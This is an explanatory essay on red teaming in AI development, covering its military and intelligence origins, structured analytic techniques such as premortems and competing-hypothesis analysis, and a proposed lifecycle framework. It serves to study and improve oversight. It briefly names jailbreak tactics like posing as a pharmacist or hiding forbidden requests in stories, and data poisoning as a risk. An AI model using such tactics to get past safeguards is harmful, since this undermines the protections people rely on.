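# Red teaming as a way of challenging assumptions in AI development: methods and evidence

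## Two meanings of red teaming, and what counts as a changed decision

Red teaming means assigning people to find what is wrong with their own organisation's plans, assumptions and conclusions. Armies and intelligence agencies developed it, and businesses later copied it. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers more narrowly to typing hostile prompts into a finished model and recording when it misbehaves. Some researchers think this narrowing was a mistake and want AI developers to challenge their own reasoning too, from the first idea for a system until its retirement. Most of the evidence on whether that would change developers' decisions comes from outside AI.

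### War games, red sides and an Army school

Red teaming grew out of war games. In 1812 the Prussian nobleman Georg Leopold von Reisswitz showed his king a tabletop game called *Kriegsspiel* ("war game"), and by 1824 his son had turned it into a training tool for the officer corps. Two teams wrote orders for an umpire, who moved the pieces and revealed only the troops that each side could have seen. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours to this game, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red ones for the enemy.

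The term "red team" is more recent. The Strategy Bridge's *Advocatus Diaboli*, a book review, dates it to the Cold War, when American officials played the communist side against a "blue" team of their colleagues. In the Sigma games, which the Pentagon ran between 1962 and 1967 to explore the conflict in Southeast Asia, the blue team represented the United States and South Vietnam, and the red team represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong. Both teams responded to a scenario with military and political moves. A control team of experts then judged the moves, updated the scenario and asked for new moves. The players included the national security adviser and the director of the CIA, according to the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion of the games.

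A red side in a war game still plays a foreign enemy. The US Army later trained people to question their own side directly, without having to play the enemy, much as an Israeli intelligence unit had done since the surprise attack of 1973. According to Coffee or Die Magazine (2020), the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were going badly, and a Pentagon team blamed groupthink and rigid preconceptions for commanders' slowness in adapting to insurgents. In 2005 the Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. UFMCS's *Red Team Handbook* defines red teaming as "a flexible cognitive approach to thinking and planning". Trained people, usually with a mandate from the leadership, use structured techniques to question stated and unstated assumptions and work out alternatives.

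### Attacking the plan and attacking the model

*Red Team* (Zenko, 2015), a book on the practice across government and business, uses the term for simulations, vulnerability probes and alternative analyses. AI developers mainly adopted the vulnerability probe, which they took from computer security, where the US National Security Agency had teams play the attacker against its classified systems in the 1980s. Testers of an AI model similarly try to make it produce something harmful and count how often they succeed. "Adversarial testing" is a clearer name for this work.

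Red teaming's origins in security limit what testers look for. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who create or reuse the test data. They argue that the field inherited security's idea of a threat as a malicious person trying to break the system. That idea poorly fits harms that need no attacker, such as when a model attaches worse stereotypes to speakers of a minority dialect who ask ordinary questions. Written instructions narrow the search further. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, varied only the instructions, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed, and found that the attacks' success rate changed with the instructions. They conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery".

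Suppose a company builds a chatbot that tells people whether their symptoms need a doctor. Testers ask it for lethal doses, pose as pharmacists and hide forbidden requests inside stories, and it refuses every request. It also scores close to full marks on medical licensing exams. The company launches it on the assumption that a model with medical knowledge will help the people who consult it. Hostile prompts can't test that assumption, because whether the model helps depends partly on the patients.

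The assumption looks false for at least one generation of models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants were asked to identify the likely condition in medical scenarios and choose what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the others used whatever source they liked. The team concluded that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement. According to a press summary by Nature Asia (2026), existing benchmarks and simulated conversations had failed to predict the difficulties that arise with real users.

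These are old models, and newer ones may be better at drawing out what a patient has left unsaid. The assumption would still need its own test, and somebody would first have to notice that it is an assumption. A red team could have noticed it in the launch plan by asking what must be true of the users for the product to work. Majumdar and colleagues object to relying on tests of something already built because the criticism comes after the choices it should have informed. They do not want to abolish adversarial testing, which remains useful because a group of sceptics is unlikely to guess the particular string of words that defeats a filter.

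### The errors that red teaming targets

The case for red teaming rests on a claim about how people reason, alone and in groups. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a study for the research institute RAND, Artner, Girven and Bruce define four errors that analysts often make, all of which have counterparts in AI development.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief, interpret ambiguous information as support, and discount evidence against it. An AI team convinced that its safety training has worked may treat each refusal as proof and dismiss harmful answers as errors in the test.

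Anchoring means that a judgement stays too close to the first important piece of information. If a developer rated its previous model a low risk for cyberattacks, the staff assessing the next one may start from that rating and raise it only slightly, even if the new model can do far more.

Groupthink is a preference for consensus, usually unconscious, that discourages other views. The UFMCS handbook opens with an example in which people with similar training and experience meet to plan the coming year. They settle most questions by what they think the leader wants and what senior staff suggest, and the plan fails. In the handbook's explanation, the most junior person in the room may have known of a problem and been afraid to contradict a superior. Something similar can happen when AI developers draw up a list of harms to test for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues warn that a definition of harm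 negotiated "in closed circles" risks being narrow. If everyone in the circle shares a background, their agreement adds little reassurance.

Mirror imaging, in intelligence work, is the assumption that foreign leaders would behave as one's own leaders would in their place. UFMCS's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009) lists it among the mistakes that Army red teams should address. Developers make the same mistake about users. An engineer who writes complete, orderly prompts may expect a worried patient to do so as well. When Bean and colleagues read through 30 of the conversations in their medical study, they found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. (The models sometimes gave misleading information back, so the users were only part of the trouble.)

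Red teaming may not correct these problems. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques reduce the errors they target, and a technique can seem well suited to a bias without reducing it.

### Design, training and deployment

What a red team can usefully challenge depends on which decisions are still open. AI development has three broad stages for this purpose.

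Design covers everything before the developer commits to building a model or a product around one. The main decisions are what problem the system should solve and for whom, which uses to rule out, what would count as success, and whether to build it at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the science, divides development into six steps, starting with data collection. By then, someone has settled most of the design questions. The false assumption behind the symptom checker belongs to the design stage.

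The training stage starts with collecting data and ends with a finished model. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with more carefully selected examples and rewards for desirable answers. Developers decide what to filter out of the data, which behaviour to reward, which test results would make them stop, and when the model meets its specification. Changing course becomes expensive at this stage, since pre-training alone takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most adversarial testing needs a model that can already answer prompts, so it comes late in this stage or after it.

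Deployment includes building the model into a usable system, releasing it and monitoring it afterwards. At this stage the developer decides who gets access, which filters and limits to add, whether to let outsiders download the model's parameters (the numbers set during training), and what would justify withdrawing the system. Use inside the company also counts as deployment, so a developer can make a serious deployment decision months before any public launch, and outsiders may not know about it. Majumdar and colleagues prefer a finer division into seven stages, ending with retirement.

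### Five levels of effect

The effect of an exercise at any of these stages can range from none to large. The table divides that range into five levels, using the invented symptom checker as an example.

| Level of effect | What would show it | Symptom checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New concerns raised | Written concerns that earlier documents lack | Reviewers write that patients may leave out important symptoms |
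| 2. Confidence changed | Estimates from the same people before and after | The product manager's estimate that users will choose the right care falls from 90% to 60% |
| 3. Plan or document changed | A comparison of two versions | The team adds a trial with real users |
| 4. Decision to proceed changed | A record of the earlier intention and of what replaced it | The company postpones the launch until the trial is over |
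| 5. Outcome improved | Less harm, or more benefit, than without the exercise | Fewer people stay at home with an illness that needs treatment |

A decision to proceed may be about a launch, the start of a training run or the funding of a project. The levels don't have to occur in order. For example, a manager can add a user trial to satisfy the reviewers while remaining as confident as before. A changed decision is not always a better one, since a persuasive red team can talk a company out of a good product.

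Claims for red teaming most easily go wrong when they treat raising concerns (level 1) as evidence of changing the decision (level 4). A long list of concerns shows mainly that the reviewers did their job, since people paid to find fault will find some. Many of the items may be trivial, mistaken or already familiar to the project team, and we can't tell from the list's length whether anyone with the power to stop the project read it and was persuaded. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track the findings, rank them by risk, act on them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. Otherwise, they write, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

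The Sigma games are an example of good warnings without a changed decision. Players in 1964 predicted that a major American bombing campaign would begin in early spring 1965, and it began on 2 March. In the game, Marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February; the real landing came on 8 March. Players also foresaw a long war with over 500,000 American troops and mass protest at home. Yet there is little evidence that the games influenced policy. Lack of access is unlikely to explain this, because several of the president's senior advisers had taken part.

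Why the decision did not change is disputed. In the Hoover Institution's (2024) account of the panel, the historian Mark Moyar argues that President Johnson expected the war to be awful but thought the alternative worse, because other Asian countries would fall to communism in turn. If Moyar is right, Johnson already accepted much of the warning but worried more about the spread of communism. An unchanged decision therefore does not prove that nobody listened. The panel's chair, Jacquelyn Schneider, also cautions against judging a game by whether its predictions came true. She is right, because a game can expose a weak plan even if events then take another course.

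Showing that red teaming changed a decision requires a record of what the organisation intended beforehand, a record of what it did afterwards, and some reason to attribute the difference to the exercise. Attribution is the hardest of these to establish. Artner and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts who used a structured technique might have reached the same conclusions without it. An experimenter can address this by assigning some groups to use the technique and others to work without it, but a company making a single launch decision has no comparison group.

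Improved outcomes (level 5) are even harder to observe, because a prevented failure leaves no trace. If the company shelves its symptom checker, nobody can identify the patients it would have misled. If the company adds follow-up questions, launches the product, and no scandal follows, an outside observer can't tell whether the questions worked or the danger was slight all along.

Actual failures are visible and easy to judge in hindsight. According to a Skeptic review of Zenko's book, one study looked at 25 years of major failures at listed American companies and concluded that greater awareness of what might go wrong could have prevented nearly half of them. That figure leaves out companies that heeded equally plausible warnings and gave up something worthwhile. The same review reports that an elaborate business war game costs more than half a million dollars and usually has no discernible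 benefit to profits. One would expect this result if the games were useless, but also roughly the same result if they occasionally prevented a disaster that nobody then saw.

This difficulty matters in practice when money is short. In October 2020 the director of the Army's school announced that the Army would withdraw its funding from 1 October 2021 and spend the $2.5 million on other priorities. The statement appears in *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020), a blog post by the training company Red Team Thinking. The school's cost was easy to state, but it would have been far harder to put a figure on the operations that went better because a graduate had objected in time.

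## How the main techniques work, step by step

Red teams rely on structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for writing down an analyst's reasoning so that other people can question it. The best-known collection is the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, published in 2009, a manual for analysts who must judge complex foreign events from incomplete and ambiguous information, despite their own mental limits. It groups 12 techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques expose the assumptions and evidence behind a judgement, contrarian techniques challenge a judgement that most colleagues accept, and imaginative techniques look for possibilities that nobody has considered.

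UFMCS included most of these procedures in its own handbook, often word for word, and added others, including the premortem. The instructions are far more detailed than the evidence that the techniques work.

### Key assumptions check

One person or a small team can do a key assumptions check in an hour or two. They write their current conclusion where everyone can see it, then list every premise that has to be true for it to hold, including unstated ones. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and whether it would stay true under all conditions. Finally, they cut the list down to the premises the conclusion can't do without and note what circumstances or information would undermine each one.

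In the invented symptom checker example, the conclusion that the tool will help patients choose the right care depends on patients mentioning the symptoms that matter, understanding the advice and acting on it. It also depends on what they would have done otherwise, which is easy to forget. A mediocre chatbot that helps people who had no other source of advice can harm people who would have used a good telephone service. UFMCS suggests asking how confident the team is in each assumption and why, whether it was true in the past but is less so now, and whether the conclusion would change if it turned out to be false. For example, the assumption that users describe their symptoms fully may have been true of the engineers who tried the prototype but may be less true of patients.

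The product is a short list of assumptions, each with a level of confidence and a sign that would show it is failing. For detailed plans, UFMCS has a slower version called the "string of pearls". The red team lists every task in the plan, along with the assumptions it rests on, the conditions it needs and its likely knock-on effects. Then it counts how often each entry recurs. A condition that 15 of 20 tasks depend on deserves the commander's attention, even if it looked minor in each task. UFMCS also judges whether an assumption is likely to be true separately from whether the plan needs it. Doubtful assumptions that the plan needs are dangerous, while those it doesn't need only add unnecessary work.

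Teams usually misuse the check by listing assumptions they can easily defend. People hold their most important assumptions unconsciously, so a team that checks its work without outside help may list only things it has already verified. An outsider who knows the subject but not the project can help. Some teams also do the check only at the start, although both the evidence and the plan have changed by the time anyone makes a decision.

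### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses is for cases where several explanations could account for the same facts. Evidence for a favourite explanation often fits the alternatives too, so analysts compare all the explanations at once and try to reject them. UFMCS's procedure, slightly simplified, is as follows.

1. People with different perspectives list all the reasonable hypotheses.
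2. They list the significant evidence and arguments.
3. They draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They mark each item as consistent with a hypothesis, inconsistent with it or not applicable.
4. They revise the table and add any hypothesis that they missed.
5. They count the entries, concentrating on what contradicts each hypothesis.
6. They ask whether the result depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if those were wrong or deceptive.
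7. They ask what evidence is absent that a given hypothesis would lead them to expect.
8. They report how likely each hypothesis is, including the weak ones, and say what future observations would change the ranking.

The method produces a table and a ranking. A manager who disagrees can point to the cell that seems wrong, which is hard to do with a page of argument. UFMCS thinks a small team whose members challenge one another's markings gets more from the method than a lone analyst, and allows a day or less to fill in the table if the information is already available.

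An analyst can still misuse the table by filling it in to support a conclusion they already favour. For instance, splitting one awkward fact into three rows makes it count three times. The more common mistake is probably to treat the final count as a measure of probability.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer changes how it trains a model, and the share of harmful answers on a fixed set of test questions falls from 4% to 1%. The safety team wants to report that the model is safer, but there are at least two other explanations. The model may have started refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Or the test questions may have leaked into the training data, so that the model learned the right responses to those questions and little else. These figures are invented.

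The team also finds that the model gives harmful answers to 3.8% of newly written questions and refuses harmless questions as often as before.

| Evidence | H1: the model is safer | H2: it refuses more of everything | H3: test questions leaked into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: harmful answers on the fixed test fall from 4% to 1% | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| E2: 3.8% harmful answers on fresh questions | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
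| E3: refusals of harmless questions unchanged | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Number of inconsistencies | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Leakage is the best explanation of the three because none of the evidence contradicts it. E1, the result the team wanted to announce, doesn't help the team choose between the explanations because all three predict it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives a more exact answer. It needs a prior for each hypothesis, meaning its probability before the evidence came in. It also needs likelihoods, which state how probable each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If the pieces of evidence are independent of one another under each hypothesis, then

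P(H | E1, E2, E3) ∝ P(H) × P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | H) × P(E3 | H).

Let the three hypotheses start out equally probable and give the evidence these likelihoods:

| | H1: safer | H2: refuses more | H3: leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of E1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood of E2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of E3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.036 | 0.0045 | 0.432 |
| Probability after the evidence | about 8% | about 1% | about 91% |

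Each value in the last row is one product divided by 0.4725, the sum of all three products. The ranking matches the count, but the count did not show that leakage was about twelve times as probable as a real improvement.

Counting inconsistencies ignores the strength of the evidence. Suppose the team wrote only 26 fresh questions and the model gave one harmful answer, which is also 3.8%. A model with a true rate of 1% would give exactly one harmful answer in 26 about 20% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 4% would do so about 37% of the time. If the team still marks E2 as inconsistent with H1 and H2, the count stays at one, two and none. But with 0.20 and 0.37 in place of 0.05 and 0.6, Bayes' rule gives roughly 34% for a safer model, 4% for more refusals and 62% for leakage. The team would then have only a suspicion worth following up.

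The count also ignores the priors. The developer might have kept its test questions on a separate system and searched the training data for copies. Before seeing the results, it might therefore have put leakage at 5%, a real improvement at 60% and more refusals at 35%. With those priors and the original likelihoods, leakage and real improvement each come out at about 48%. Two people who agree on every cell of the table can reasonably reach different conclusions if their priors differ.

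Bayes' rule depends on likelihoods that somebody has to supply, and a figure such as 0.05 can look more exact than the guess behind it. The pieces of evidence may also not be independent. If a second group reran the same fresh questions and the team entered the result as a new row, the calculation would push the probability of leakage above 99%, even though the rerun added little information. Neither method can rank a hypothesis that nobody listed. For example, the developer might have trained the model on questions in the same style as the test without leaking any test questions, and that would fit all three pieces of evidence as well as leakage does.

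Steps six and seven are the most useful here. Without E2, a safer model and a leak are equally probable, so the fresh questions are the only evidence favoring leakage. Those questions might just be harder than the old ones, and checking this requires the previous model's results on them, which are missing. If the previous model also gives harmful answers about 4% of the time, the training change achieved very little. If it does so 12% of the time, the new model is safer, and leakage can't be the only explanation.

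### Devil's advocacy

Devil's advocacy is the simplest of the contrarian techniques. Someone makes the best case they can against the prevailing view, whether or not they disagree with it. According to the usual account, which UFMCS repeats, the technique began when the Roman Catholic Church appointed a person to find reasons why a candidate should not become a saint. The Church did this because a candidate's admirers tended to overlook unflattering evidence, and a mistake would have embarrassed the Church.

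In *Devil's Advocacy*, an unsigned summary of the CIA's method, the advocate first sets out the main judgement, its key assumptions and the supporting evidence. The advocate then picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge and checks the information for doubtful validity, possible deception and major gaps. UFMCS describes the task more aggressively, as proving the opposite of the stated belief. The advocate uses the original evidence, especially anything colleagues ignored, and searches for new evidence against the belief.

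The advocate produces a written or spoken case for the other side. For the symptom checker, the advocate might argue that the product will leave patients worse off than a search engine would, and cite the conversations in which testers from outside the company left out a symptom. The audience needs to know that the case is one-sided, because an advocate may properly leave out everything favourable to the product, and the case is then a poor guide to whether the company should launch.

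According to the summary, a manager can also use devil's advocacy to reaffirm a group's confidence in its judgement. This is risky because, if everyone knows that the manager hopes to be reassured, the advocate has a motive to lose, and the group may end up surer of a bad plan. The choice of advocate can have the same effect. UFMCS's *Red Teaming Handbook v7*, a later edition, says that staffing a red team with people the organisation "can afford to give up" is sure to fail. It also says that a red team must have "top cover", meaning a senior person who protects the challengers. Even a well-protected advocate may be arguing a case they don't believe, and listeners can often tell. Authentic dissent avoids that problem because the dissenter does hold the minority view, but a manager can't produce it by assigning a role.

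### Team A/Team B

Team A/Team B gives each side a fair hearing when an organisation is already split into two camps. Each position has its own team, which reviews all the relevant information, develops the best case for the position, identifies what further information would strengthen that case, and sets out its assumptions, evidence and logic. The teams then present their cases, question each other and reply. A jury of colleagues from neither team listens, asks its own questions and recommends what research to do next.

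In an AI company, the product group might think a model is ready for release while the safety group wants another month of tests. A compromise paper would probably reduce the disagreement to a sentence about "remaining uncertainties". Two papers, one for each position, might show that the groups agree about the test results but disagree about how many users will try to misuse the product, a question somebody could investigate. UFMCS says that senior officials often learn more from well-argued conflicting views than from an assessment that hides them. If the positions have hardened, it suggests making people argue the side they normally oppose.

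A full exercise takes a lot of staff time, so UFMCS reserves it for long-standing disputes and decisions with far-reaching consequences. Giving both positions equal time suggests that both deserve it, which will mislead an audience if one of them is hopeless, and the format also favours skilled debaters. In UFMCS's version, the jury says what the organisation should find out next, and it would be a mistake to treat its verdict as a finding about who is right.

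### What-if and high-impact/low-probability analysis

Both of these techniques concern an event that most people in the organisation think won't happen. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, analysts ask what the event would mean if it happened. They define the outcome clearly and work out one or more plausible pathways to it, including triggers such as a natural disaster or a leader's sudden illness. They list early signs for each pathway and look for factors that could deflect a bad outcome.

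What-if analysis begins with a plain statement of the accepted view. The analysts then assume that an unlikely event has happened and think backwards from it, specifying what must have occurred at each stage. Even people who consider the event very unlikely can explain how it might have happened, whereas arguing over whether it could happen tends to bring out the same positions as before.

The company starts by assuming that next March a regulator has ordered its symptom checker off the market, then works backwards. The regulator must have had a file of cases from doctors, who would have noticed a pattern only if they had asked patients what the chatbot had told them. The company concludes that harm could go on for months before anyone connected it with the product, and that it should ask hospitals to report cases from the first day. A high-impact analysis of the same product might start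 from an update that makes it give everyone with chest pain the same bad advice. Because all users rely on the same model, this error would endanger far more people than one careless doctor could.

The two methods overlap a good deal. UFMCS says what-if analysis focuses less on consequences, but still lists assessing them as one of its steps. In practice, the emphasis depends on whether people doubt the event could happen or have never thought about how bad it would be.

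Both methods produce a chain of events and a list of signs to watch for. People misuse them by mistaking a convincing chain for a probable one. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. If a pathway has five steps and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole pathway has a probability of about 3%. UFMCS sensibly wants analysts to suspend judgement about likelihood while they construct the story, but somebody has to assess it afterwards.

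### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem for project teams. It resembles what-if analysis, except that the event is always the failure of the team's own plan, and the people who made the plan explain the failure. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes it as the opposite of a postmortem, which comes too late to help the patient.

1. **The team learns the plan.** People can't explain the failure of something they don't understand.
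2. **The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.** Most people do worry about what might go wrong, but the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on an earlier book by Klein, explains that they unconsciously limit the search because they assume that the plan will work. Starting from certain failure removes that assumption.
3. **Everyone silently writes down reasons for the failure, for two or three minutes.** UFMCS has people write alone first so that the group draws on each member's own experience and doesn't overlook good ideas. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people would normally keep quiet about because they seem impolitic.
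4. **Each person in turn reads out one reason, and the rounds continue until the lists are empty.** A senior or talkative member therefore can't use up the session, and a quiet one has to contribute. Klein starts with the project manager. In the example in McKinsey's *Premortems*, the project leader goes first to show that candour is safe.
5. **The project manager goes through the list and strengthens the plan.** The National Weather Service advises dealing with the two or three greatest concerns at once and holding another meeting about the rest.
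6. **The team looks at the list again every three or four months.** This keeps people alert to problems that may be starting.

The ban on repeating a reason makes criticism mildly competitive. Someone who raises a problem at an ordinary kickoff meeting may seem disloyal, but in a premortem the same remark shows that the speaker has thought of something the others missed. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organisation MITRE, describes how Klein showed the need for this at a class in 2022. Klein gave participants time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments, and nobody spoke. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up, including McDermott's.

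One of Klein's own cases shows how the silence can hide both a problem and its solution. A team was adapting advanced algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. In the premortem, a member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, so the software would take hours when users needed quick results. The algorithm's developers had already created a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted the shortcut and the project succeeded. Klein chose the story to recommend the method, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it does show a premortem changing a plan (level 3).

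Instructions for the premortem vary. UFMCS limits the session to 30 minutes and places it just before the war game in which staff try out a plan. The National Weather Service allows an hour. In MITRE's *Premortem*, participants first describe the failure in vivid detail without discussing its causes, and later compare that description with the team's definition of success. This can reveal that a project could meet all its targets and still fail. For example, the symptom checker could reach a million users and a high satisfaction score while sending people to the wrong place. But MITRE replaces Klein's turn-taking, which protects quiet people, with a general discussion.

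A premortem usually produces a list of reasons the project might fail and a revised plan, though many sessions probably yield only the list. McDermott asks participants for reasons more specific than "budget, time, or management", which a project manager can't act on, and gives them two more minutes to write what they themselves could do to prevent the fiasco. According to the National Weather Service, teams often do ordinary problem analysis with a subtle message that nobody should find a reason to stop. Participants would get the same message if a premortem were held the week before a launch that the company had already advertised.

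The National Weather Service considers it an advantage that a premortem needs no outsiders, who are expensive and rarely come back for repeated meetings. The exercise brings out what team members know but haven't said, so the lack of outsiders is also a limitation. If no one on the team has ever watched a frightened patient type, that situation may be missing from the list.

### Alternative scenarios

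The contrarian techniques suit a group that is too sure of one answer. Alternative scenarios are for situations too complex or uncertain for anyone to trust a single forecast. They are imaginative techniques, along with brainstorming and "red team analysis". In the CIA's scheme, "red team analysis" means only playing a foreign adversary, often by writing memos in the adversary's voice. UFMCS calls this an "initiatives group".

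The organisers first interview experts and officials to decide what question the scenarios should address. A group from inside and outside the organisation then brainstorms the forces that could affect the answer and agrees on the two that are most important and most uncertain. Each force becomes an axis with contrasting outcomes at its ends, and crossing the two axes gives four possible worlds. For each world, the group writes a story of how it could come about and lists early signs of it. Decision-makers then ask how their current plan would do in each world, and whether another plan would do better across all four or in a particular one.

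The makers of the symptom checker might build four scenarios from two uncertainties, how patients use it (before seeing a doctor, or instead of seeing one) and how governments regulate it (lightly, or as a medical device). A plan to launch quickly and improve the product later could do well if patients still see doctors and regulation is light. But the plan is dangerous if patients stop seeing doctors and regulation stays light, because neither a doctor nor an official would catch the errors. The company might therefore decide to tell certain users to see a doctor regardless of the model's output, which would have little downside in the other three scenarios.

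A full exercise can be a workshop of several days with trained facilitators. UFMCS recommends involving the decision-makers, because a report conveys the results less well. It adds that most participants find the process as useful as the finished product. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the workshop changed anything. The usual failure is to write the stories and then not test the plan against them. Another is to pick two axes that are correlated. If governments would certainly regulate any product that replaced doctors, the dangerous world above would be almost impossible, and the group would have spent a quarter of its effort on it. Participants may also treat the world they like best as the forecast, which defeats the purpose of considering several.

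### Indicators

Indicators are observable events that a team would expect to see if a particular hypothesis or scenario were coming true. The CIA counts them among the diagnostic techniques, though several other methods end with a list of them. UFMCS has analysts write a separate list for each hypothesis or scenario, review the lists regularly, and judge which hypothesis is most likely by counting the indicators that have changed. It can help to keep two lists for each, one of signs that it is happening and one of signs that it isn't.

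Agreeing on the list before the events happen is valuable in a divided organisation. Suppose the product manager believes that patients will use the symptom checker sensibly and the safety lead doubts it. They can probably agree beforehand that a rise in emergency admissions among recent users would support the safety lead's view. If they wait until admissions have risen, the product manager will find it easy to think of other causes.

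A good indicator is likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under the others. Rising user numbers are a poor indicator because they would fit both a helpful symptom checker and one that is only persuasive. Counting changed indicators has the same flaw as counting inconsistencies. It gives each one equal weight, even though one hospital's report of a preventable death may outweigh ten small changes in user satisfaction.

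UFMCS also warns that a well-developed list can mislead analysts if an adversary planted some of the information behind it. An AI developer can make the same mistake without an adversary. In the worked example, the team used the fixed test as an indicator of safety. If the test's questions leaked into training, its scores stayed reassuring even after it had stopped measuring what the team cared about.

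### Choosing a technique

The techniques vary widely in the time and people they require. A premortem takes between 20 minutes and an hour and an assumptions check takes an hour or two, while a scenario exercise or a full Team A/Team B debate can occupy several people for days. UFMCS recommends checking assumptions at the start of a project and again just before the end. Competing hypotheses and indicators are useful throughout, as new information arrives. The contrarian methods challenge an existing view, so they are used once one has formed. Devil's advocacy is particularly suitable near the end if nobody has seriously questioned the consensus for some time.

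| Technique | Family | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | Diagnostic | What must be true for our conclusion to hold? |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Diagnostic | Which explanation does the evidence contradict least? |
| Indicators | Diagnostic | What would we see early on if this were really happening? |
| Devil's advocacy | Contrarian | What is the best case against the view we share? |
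| Team A/Team B | Contrarian | What exactly do our two camps disagree about? |
| What-if analysis | Contrarian | If the event we ruled out has happened, how did it come about? |
| High-impact/low-probability analysis | Contrarian | How bad would this unlikely event be, and what could soften it? |
| Premortem | Added by UFMCS | Our plan has failed; why? |
| Alternative scenarios | Imaginative | Would our plan survive a future we don't expect? |

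## Proposals for using the techniques throughout an AI system's life

The CIA and the US Army wrote their manuals for intelligence reports and military plans, so an AI developer has to work out which decisions the techniques should apply to, and when. Majumdar and colleagues made the fullest proposal, published in the proceedings of an October 2025 conference on machine learning for information security. They want red teaming to begin before anyone writes code. Much of their advice is typical of security specialists.

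### Two levels and seven stages

One proposal divides red teaming into two levels. System-level ("macro-level") red teaming covers the whole life of an AI system, including its users and the organisation around it. Model-level ("micro-level") red teaming is adversarial testing of the model.

Findings at each level should guide work at the other. If the system-level team behind the hypothetical symptom checker learns that most patients will type on a phone late at night, the testers should try short, misspelled messages. If the testers find that the model forgets early symptoms in long conversations, the system-level team should find out how long real conversations last.

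System-level work has seven stages. Majumdar and colleagues provide questions for the first two. From the data stage onwards, they mostly list risks, which are reworded as questions in the table.

| Stage | Broad stage | Examples of what a red team would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Design | Does this problem need AI at all? Who wants the project, and why? What must the system never do? |
| Design | Design | How might people game the system or rely on it too much? How does it express uncertainty? Would the planned oversight work? |
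| Data | Training | Which people and rare cases are missing? Could someone plant harmful examples or identify individuals? |
| Development | Training | Could someone tamper with the code, the software libraries or the model files? Have the training settings introduced a bias? |
| Deployment | Deployment | What happens if an update fails? Do real users behave as the developers expected? |
| Maintenance | Deployment | Would monitoring catch a slow decline? Is retraining riskier than leaving the model alone? |
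| Retirement | Deployment | What happens to the stored data? Who still depends on the system? |

The inception questions differ most from current practice because they allow the answer that nobody should build the system. Majumdar and colleagues suggest imagining a product that works technically but fails commercially, ethically or socially. This is close to a premortem, which they recommend doing before development starts. They also want the people behind a project to state what they could never allow it to do. For the symptom checker, one rule might be that it must never tell someone with a heart attack to wait until morning. Writing this down exposes the assumption that the model can recognise a heart attack from what a frightened person types.

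Retirement is the easiest stage of an AI system's life to forget. Staff may assume that a replacement works like the old system, but it may fail in different ways. For example, if an old symptom checker always flagged dangerous drug combinations, doctors may assume that the new one does too.

Majumdar and colleagues add six recommendations for coordinating all this:

1. Study the whole system, since AI agents, users and tools can produce behaviour together that none of them shows alone.
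2. Combine red teaming with ordinary testing, and look at long-term effects on users and jobs as well as the immediate output.
3. Create shared channels for reporting flaws, with legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, because a flaw in one model may exist in others.
4. Pass findings in both directions between the system-level and model-level teams.
5. Analyse threats that arise only when several components or agents interact.
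6. Keep watching for changes in behaviour after release.

None of the six recommendations specifies who may stop a project. Majumdar and colleagues describe the original form of red teaming as part of deciding whether a project should go ahead, but a company could adopt all their recommendations and still leave that decision to a product manager who ignores the red team. Red teaming might then do no more than raise new concerns (level 1).

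They admit that the framework requires departments to cooperate in ways that many organisations would have to learn, and that it needs software tools that don't exist yet. They also concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people around them. A security tester who finds an unlocked door can usually show that it is unlocked and later confirm that the repair worked, but a red team that asks whether patients will understand the symptom checker's advice may get a different answer from each group of patients.

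The paper argues for the framework but reports no experiment testing it and no case of a company that followed the seven stages and decided differently as a result. It also doesn't prioritize its long list of questions, so a team with little time has to guess which ones matter.

### What a red team could challenge during training

The framework is least detailed on challenging assumptions during development, the stage where developers spend the most money. For the data stage, Majumdar and colleagues tell red teams to challenge the assumption that the data represent the population, and they warn that old biases can persist in the data. Most of their other advice on data concerns privacy, poisoning and access. For development, they concentrate on tampering, compromised software libraries and weak points where the model connects to other systems. They mention that training choices can introduce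 bias, but they don't ask whether the model is learning the right thing.

At least three assumptions deserve a challenge before a large training run, and again while it is going on.

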